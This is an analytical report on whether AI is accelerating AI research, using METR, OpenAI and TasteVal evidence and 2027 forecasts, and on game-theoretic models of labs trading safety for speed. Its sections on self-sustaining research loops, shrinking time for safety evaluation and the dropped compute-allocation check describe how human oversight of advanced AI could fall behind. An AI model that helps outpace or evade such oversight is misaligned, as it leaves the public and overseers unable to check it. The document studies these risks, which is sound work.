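Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Those are reasons to trust its staff's judgement, but the public has to rely on that judgement more than it would if the data were available.

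A sudden change in training methods can look like the start of a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Companies were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allowed models five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions.

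### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, pretraining loss figures. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it learns to hold a conversation or complete tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

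*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same body of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

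However, progress was less even than the fitted lines suggest. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a drop that would have taken more than three years at the slow trend's rate, so large jumps happened before 2026 too. The record also doesn't show what caused the recent fall. AI systems or human researchers could have found better methods, or OpenAI could have used more computing or better data.

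Loss misses part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that the curve does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studies open models, whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

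### Whether AI can choose good experiments

If AI only wrote code, people would soon become the bottleneck, because they would still have to decide what to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured whether models can do part of that job. They gave each model eight research problems, such as choosing text for pretraining or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every attempt. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

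Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the model was compared with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 reached equivalent results 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would typically need ten. Each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

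The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared final scores, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months relative to the experts', with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching a good researcher's results, but their lead is smaller when both use the full 40 hours.

The models have not shown much originality either. An AI reviewer checked 540 of their final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The human experts also produced none, so the result reflects the limits of 40-hour projects as much as the limits of AI. Experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs, which one of the leading models rarely did.

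Every problem also came with a clear score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance. The test also leaves out a difficult part of real research, choosing which problem to work on.

Better experiments could strengthen the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, because they get more progress from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that they could make the loop self-sustaining if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, the loop sustains itself only if the returns from making AI researchers more capable, rather than running more of them, are in the upper half of the estimated range and experiments take no more than about 30 per cent of the spending. Experiments use so much of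 the computing that, on this calculation, today's companies are probably still short of the threshold.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

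Some evidence supports such short timelines. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Well-informed people have also been underestimating progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

But the forecasts go well beyond the measurements. Anthropic's evidence covers about a year and consists mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check, as is also true of TasteVal's problems. An agent can try a thousand ways to make a program faster because it can time each one and pick the best. It gets much less feedback when deciding whether a research programme is worth five years of work, or whether a company should trust a new model with its customers.

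This gap leaves the prediction about replacing AI researchers more plausible than the one about virtually all tasks. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI, so AI research could accelerate even if progress at most other work did not. However, even AI research includes judgements that are hard to check. Kapoor and his co-authors would add that organisations take time to use new abilities.

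Forecasting models are also very sensitive to figures that nobody has measured well. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, using one forecaster's settings from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They changed only how fast research judgement improves as models become more capable, and they had to assume that the recent trend would continue and would apply to skills they had not tested. There is good evidence for a faster pace on checkable tasks but much weaker evidence that the acceleration will sustain itself through 2027, although that remains possible.

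### Less time for safety work

Even a temporary acceleration would leave less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. Suppose a company produces a major new model every 12 months, and making each one safe takes 12 months of work. If development doubles in speed, the safety team has only six months. If AI also makes half of the team's work four times as fast but cannot speed up the rest, the team still needs seven and a half months.

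Some safety work, such as searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, can speed up along with the rest of AI research, but other parts depend on judgements that AI makes less well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The test had only 92 pairs, and experts can be wrong about which research will prove useful.

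Outside scrutiny also takes time. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it discussed. If research were moving twice as fast as before, a four-month delay would cover as much progress as used to take eight months.

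*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The delay would matter far more in that case, because a company could train several new generations of models before anyone had finished evaluating the first. Proposals to slow development, including Amodei's, aim to prevent this.

A company could also protect safety work by giving it a larger share of its researchers and chips as development sped up. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether any company does this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

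## Why competing developers may give up safety for speed

A company that devotes less of its computing power to safety can move faster, which raises both its chance of beating its rivals and the chance of a disaster. It keeps most of the gain if it wins, but bears only part of the harm if its system causes a disaster, because its rivals and the public suffer too.

Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. Unsafe work can also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, so each lab's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If only one lab cuts its safety work, it wins 80 per cent of the time, but the risk of disaster rises to 20 per cent. If both cut their safety work, each again wins half the time and the risk is 35 per cent.

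| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A 0.475, B 0.475 | A 0.16, B 0.64 |
| Lab A cuts safety | A 0.64, B 0.16 | A 0.325, B 0.325 |

With these numbers, Lab A's managers do better by cutting safety whatever Lab B does. If B is careful, cutting gives A 0.64 instead of 0.475. If B cuts, cutting gives A 0.325 instead of 0.16. B's managers reason the same way, so both labs cut. Each ends up with about a third less than if both had been careful, because the risk of disaster is seven times as high and neither lab is more likely to win. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

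Cutting safety is tempting because it changes a lab's chance of winning more than the chance of avoiding a disaster. Against a careful rival, it raises Lab A's chance of winning by 60 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.8, but lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster by only 16 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.8. The table also leaves out everyone who works for neither lab, who face the 35 per cent risk with no chance of winning the prize.

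These numbers are illustrative, and different ones could remove the dilemma. Researchers have modelled how developers choose how careful to be, to find out what makes the temptation to give up safety for speed stronger or weaker.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Economists have modelled races for patents since at least 1979, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied the idea to AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful system. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

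A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's success as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. In the two-lab example the enmity is 1, because losing is worth no more than a disaster.

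The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, teams often differ in capability by several points, while a team that abandons all its precautions gains only one point. If μ is 0.1, which team wins depends almost entirely on how many precautions each one takes.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

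- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ.
- Its AI becomes riskier. This matters to the team only in the cases where it was going to win anyway, so the cost is ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

if that is below 1, and total safety otherwise. Adding teams lowers safety because each team wins less often, and so pays less often for its own recklessness, while the gain from a small cut stays the same.

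Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these disaster risks:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
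| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, a team's precautions depend on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability will skimp on safety if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows where it stands, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team that is ahead by 0.2 takes only a fifth of the possible precautions and causes a disaster four times out of five. A team that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe and still win.

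Extra teams make the race safer in the exceptional case where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (μ is high). With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Another exception is that full information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if both teams know each other's capability and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

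In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know far more about one another from public benchmarks and disclosures such as OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. If the model is right, this openness could make a close race more dangerous. But Armstrong and his co-authors point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and their model doesn't include a regulator or auditor who could use the information.

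Proposals for easing this competition include lowering enmity between teams by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams through mergers. Mergers may be less effective when the merged teams still have a rival abroad. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes that combining Western projects would reduce racing among them, but that the effect on the race with China is unclear, since either side might speed up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.

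### Splitting an industry among more firms

In the 2013 model, a team can always choose total safety if it accepts a lower score. Real companies, however, have limited budgets to divide between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms raises both the industry's speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

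A simpler model than theirs can illustrate the effect. Suppose an industry has £90 billion, divided equally among *n* firms. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding a disaster is the fraction of its own budget that went on safety. The losers get nothing. A firm that spends a fraction *a* of its budget on speed, while each rival spends *b*, can then expect

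*a*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + (*n* − 1)*b*)

When every firm makes its best choice, each spends a fraction (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) on speed, where *n* is the number of firms. With two firms the fraction is a third, so the industry spends £30 billion on speed and the disaster risk is 33 per cent. With five firms the fraction is four ninths, so the industry spends £40 billion on speed and the risk is 44 per cent. The risk rises, even though the industry has no more money and its managers are no more reckless, because each firm has more rivals to beat and is less likely to be the one whose safety spending matters.

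Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value once the chance of doom is counted. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

Firms may have reason to keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth −2 to every firm, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. Winning the race is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and all the firms would be better off if nobody built the system. But a firm that drops out while a rival carries on can expect −0.8, because it still faces the 40 per cent risk of disaster and has no chance of the prize. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the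 one that wins".

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm could want such rules without being especially public-spirited or lying about the danger.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can use them to increase both safety work and speed. Restricting computing power might therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with two or three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't say how many firms the critical size would be in practice.

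### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

Many people would expect developers to become more cautious as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that under certain conditions its size makes no difference. Tan, who works in finance, considers two developers deciding when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, π the chance that it is aligned, *D* the damage that a misaligned system does to each developer, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of the value that goes to the loser. The two payoffs are

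leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines because the follower suffers the disaster too. When a developer compares leading with following, the term cancels. Leading is better once *V* passes

*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

which does not contain *D*. Damage does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader breaks even only when *V* reaches

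*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A developer in this region expects a loss from deploying but would still rather deploy than be beaten by a rival.

Suppose that the loser gets nothing, the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, deployment costs £8 billion and the AGI is worth £20 billion:

| Damage to each developer | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the rival deploys first | Suicide region |
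|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | −£12 billion | −£20 billion | AGI worth £10–35 billion |
| £1,000 billion | −£192 billion | −£200 billion | AGI worth £10–260 billion |

The advantage of going first is £8 billion in both rows. A tenfold increase in the damage doesn't deter either developer, but it greatly widens the range of values at which they deploy at an expected loss.

The table leaves out the case in which neither developer deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than any result in the table, so a developer that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. Tan's conclusion depends on the rival being about to deploy, as Tan acknowledges when comparing the model with one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Tan assumes that the race has already begun, whereas in RAND's model the developers first decide whether to race, and a large enough danger can keep both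 out.

The same assumption explains much of Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. In the nuclear case, Tan sets the payoff from waiting at about zero, since a country that waits survives as long as its enemy is deterred. The damage from war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. In the AGI case, if one developer waits, its rival deploys. The two cases would look more alike if each developer could see that the other was holding back.

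The damage from a disaster matters again if a developer thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 85 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's 80 per cent. Going first then reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth £50 billion if the damage would be £1,000 billion. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example, it is large enough that the developer would deploy an AGI with no commercial value to stop its rival from deploying one. Both developers can believe that their own system is safer, and the more a developer with this belief fears disaster, the more it wants to go first.

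Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. Tan argues that an accident would raise developers' estimates of *D*, which cancels out of the formula. However, under the same formula, an accident could still cause delay if it taught developers that their alignment methods are less reliable than they thought. If the chance of alignment fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the value at which they would race to deploy would double from £10 billion to £20 billion.

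A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system would also raise that threshold, as would giving the loser a share of the prize, because neither cancels out. In the example, a quarter share would double the threshold. Tan calculates that a penalty would have to be twice *D* to make the developers act as a planner who cared about both of them would want, and concedes that nobody could put up that much money against global ruin. Even this planner ignores harm to anyone but the two developers.

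### What the models take for granted

In all three models, being first is very valuable. Tan goes furthest, assuming that the winner would dominate its rival militarily, politically and economically. So far, companies that come second in AI have done quite well. Several companies sell leading AI models, and a firm whose model falls behind can catch up with its next one. The race to AGI might be different, but none of the three models provides evidence that it would be. The temptation to cut safety is weaker if the prize is smaller or the runners-up share it.

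In the models, more safety also means less speed. This is plainly true of some kinds of safety work, as when a company delays a release for three months of testing. But customers want agents that follow instructions, so alignment research can help a company sell its agents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits. He still expects the race to make it harder for companies to concentrate on the risks of autonomous AI, and he thinks only legislation can solve this.

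In the models, developers know how dangerous their work is, but real developers disagree about the danger, which makes it difficult to test the theories by watching what companies do. Tan notes that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, and considers this consistent with the suicide region. It is equally consistent with leaders not believing the warnings. Tan also cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. That decision followed the resignations of the team's two leaders, and doesn't by itself show that pressure from rivals was the cause.

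Nor do the models imply that competition always destroys safety. Tan describes Armstrong and his co-authors as arguing that it inevitably will, but in their model two teams can choose total safety if capability matters enough. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, the result depends on the level of risk. Developers in this model copy whatever strategy has been paying best. Those who ignore safety work *s* times as fast, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is close, the model has three zones:

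- If the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers ignore safety, and as a group they earn more by doing so.
- If it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe developers do better and others copy them.
- Between the two, the group would earn more by being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the middle zone covers setback risks from 33 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps only in this zone and could do harm when the risk is lower. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average gain, and in their model a setback harms only developers. A 30 per cent risk may be acceptable when developers stand to lose only their investment, but not when bystanders could die, so the advice against regulating low risks doesn't apply to disasters that harm the public.

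### If a careful developer stops

Some people who take the danger seriously conclude that careful developers should keep competing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

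Competition led Anthropic to change its safety commitments. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the February 2026 version, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic has, however, made some promises that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

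The argument can spread from one company to the next. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's rivals will be less careful, and it will have a stronger reason not to hold back alone.

In the international version of this argument, the feared rival is an authoritarian state rather than a careless company. In a May 2026 post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", because the leaders can shape the rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in 2024, calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.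 He reasoned that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by winning, so each would expect the others to break out of the treaty.

In January 2026, Amodei thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for developers to slow down, although he still held that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he works in the field, arguing that the odds of AI turning out well are not fixed and that when many actors can build powerful systems, a great deal depends on how they do it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used the argument about authoritarian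 rivals against Amodei's proposal to slow down.

Whether a careful developer makes the world safer by staying in the race depends on how its rivals would behave without it. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would run a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it won, while its rivals would run a 30 per cent risk. The overall risk is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 per cent. If the careful developer leaves and its rivals don't change their behaviour, the risk rises to 30 per cent, and Anthropic's argument is correct. But perhaps they were neglecting safety partly to keep up with it. If its departure led them to reduce their risk to 20 per cent, the overall risk would be slightly lower than if it had stayed.

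The argument therefore assumes that rivals would not slow down much. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the company could quietly speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also describes conditions under which two rivals would both pause. A Chinese company might respond less to an American slowdown than another American company would, but the models can't settle how particular companies would behave.

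It is also unclear how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count as a lead, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming US advantage. If AI became powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether the contest will be decided in a short window, noting that Amodei's date for transformative AI had already moved from 2026–27 to 2028.

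The claim that a careful developer must stay at the frontier to do safety research has another weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers need to know what level of AI capability they can handle safely, measure how close they are to that limit, and stop before they cross it. Much safety research goes into these measurements, but they lose much of their value if racing keeps a developer from stopping.

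A developer can slow down without stopping altogether, and the case against unilateral restraint is weaker for small delays. In the version of Armstrong and his co-authors' model where every team knows everyone's capability, a leader with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.5 can take half of the possible precautions and still win. If that leader took fewer precautions and cited the runner-up as the reason, it would increase the risk of disaster without improving its chance of winning.

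## When competing developers hold back

Whether the two labs in the earlier example face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is to cut safety. Suppose the prize, the chances of winning and the 5 per cent risk when both labs are careful stay the same, but cutting safety makes a disaster more likely than before. Lab A can then expect:

| Risk if one lab cuts / if both cut | Both are careful | Only A cuts | Only A is careful | Both cut |
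|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 35% (the original example) | 0.475 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| 50% / 70% | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 80% / 95% | 0.475 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

When the risks are 50 and 70 per cent, Lab A does best by copying Lab B. If B is careful, A gets 0.475 by being careful and 0.40 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0.15 by doing the same and only 0.10 by being careful. The same is true for B, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both cut corners. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. When the risks are 80 and 95 per cent, each lab does better by being careful whatever the other does.

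A stag hunt is a problem of trust, because Lab A does best to be careful if it is certain that Lab B will be. In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by cutting safety even with that certainty, so a promise from B doesn't change A's choice. With risks of 50 and 70 per cent, A should be careful in the stag hunt if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will be.

Restraint also requires the labs to believe the risk is high. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 50 per cent if one lab cuts safety and 70 per cent if both do, but Lab B's managers think the figures are 20 and 35. B will cut safety whatever A does. Lab A's managers know the true risks and can predict B's choice. Their expected payoff is 0.10 if they are careful and 0.15 if they cut safety, so they cut it too. One sceptical lab can therefore pull a well-informed one into a race. If the true risks were 80 and 95 per cent,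 A would stay careful, but B's mistake would still leave everyone with an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

Self-interest alone keeps the labs careful only when the risk is very high. In this example, they remain in a prisoner's dilemma until a single lab cutting safety measures raises the risk of disaster to about 41 per cent. People outside the labs would presumably want them to stop cutting at a much lower risk.

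### Racing and pacing over time

The labs in the example choose only once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

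There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, or rate of disasters, stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and the threshold widens. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the systems they have already built remain.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about such harm.

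The paper concentrates on two patterns of behaviour:

- **Racing:** both firms always go at full speed.
- **Pacing:** firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

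Let λ be the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the true, possibly rising one. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth the risk even for two firms that trust each other completely. The upper limit is the growth a leader gives up by slowing to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

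Suppose α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4 and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then hazards of 10 and 30 per cent a year, so firms that care only about profit would race despite a 9 per cent yearly hazard of losing everything. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the limits would fall to 2 and 6 per cent, because pacing would reduce growth much less. Faster safety research can therefore make firms more willing to hold back, as well as making their systems safer. Patient firms are also more willing to hold back, since they give more weight to the dangers that come later in a race.

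In the middle region both firms usually prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but the leader has no reason to accept it unless it expects the rival to slow down once they are level.

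Starting late makes restraint harder. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would mean a long period of danger with no growth. Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe, because under some conditions both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying at the threshold.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

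In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of the model in which each firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly goes at full speed builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it even after its rival starts to race.

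With the same numbers as before, safety at half of full speed, a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | About 15 months |
| 20% a year | Nearly 3 years |

The lower the risk, the faster rivals need to find out about each other's progress for pacing to hold. If the risk is 30 per cent or more, pacing holds however long that takes, because a firm would not want to race even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR's staff have done, could help rivals find out sooner.

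Openness is more useful when a firm can respond if a rival speeds up, since the prospect of a response discourages the rival from doing so. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals can make a close race more dangerous, but the teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to what others do.

Like the earlier models, this one assumes that developers know how dangerous their work is. If the true hazard were 20 per cent a year but they thought it was 5 per cent, they would race even with complete openness about capabilities. Evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much for restraint as evidence about what rivals are doing.

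### Races played by people and by language models

Models of this kind assume that players work out their best strategy, which people often fail to do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a race online for small sums of money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, each playing a technology company. In every round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

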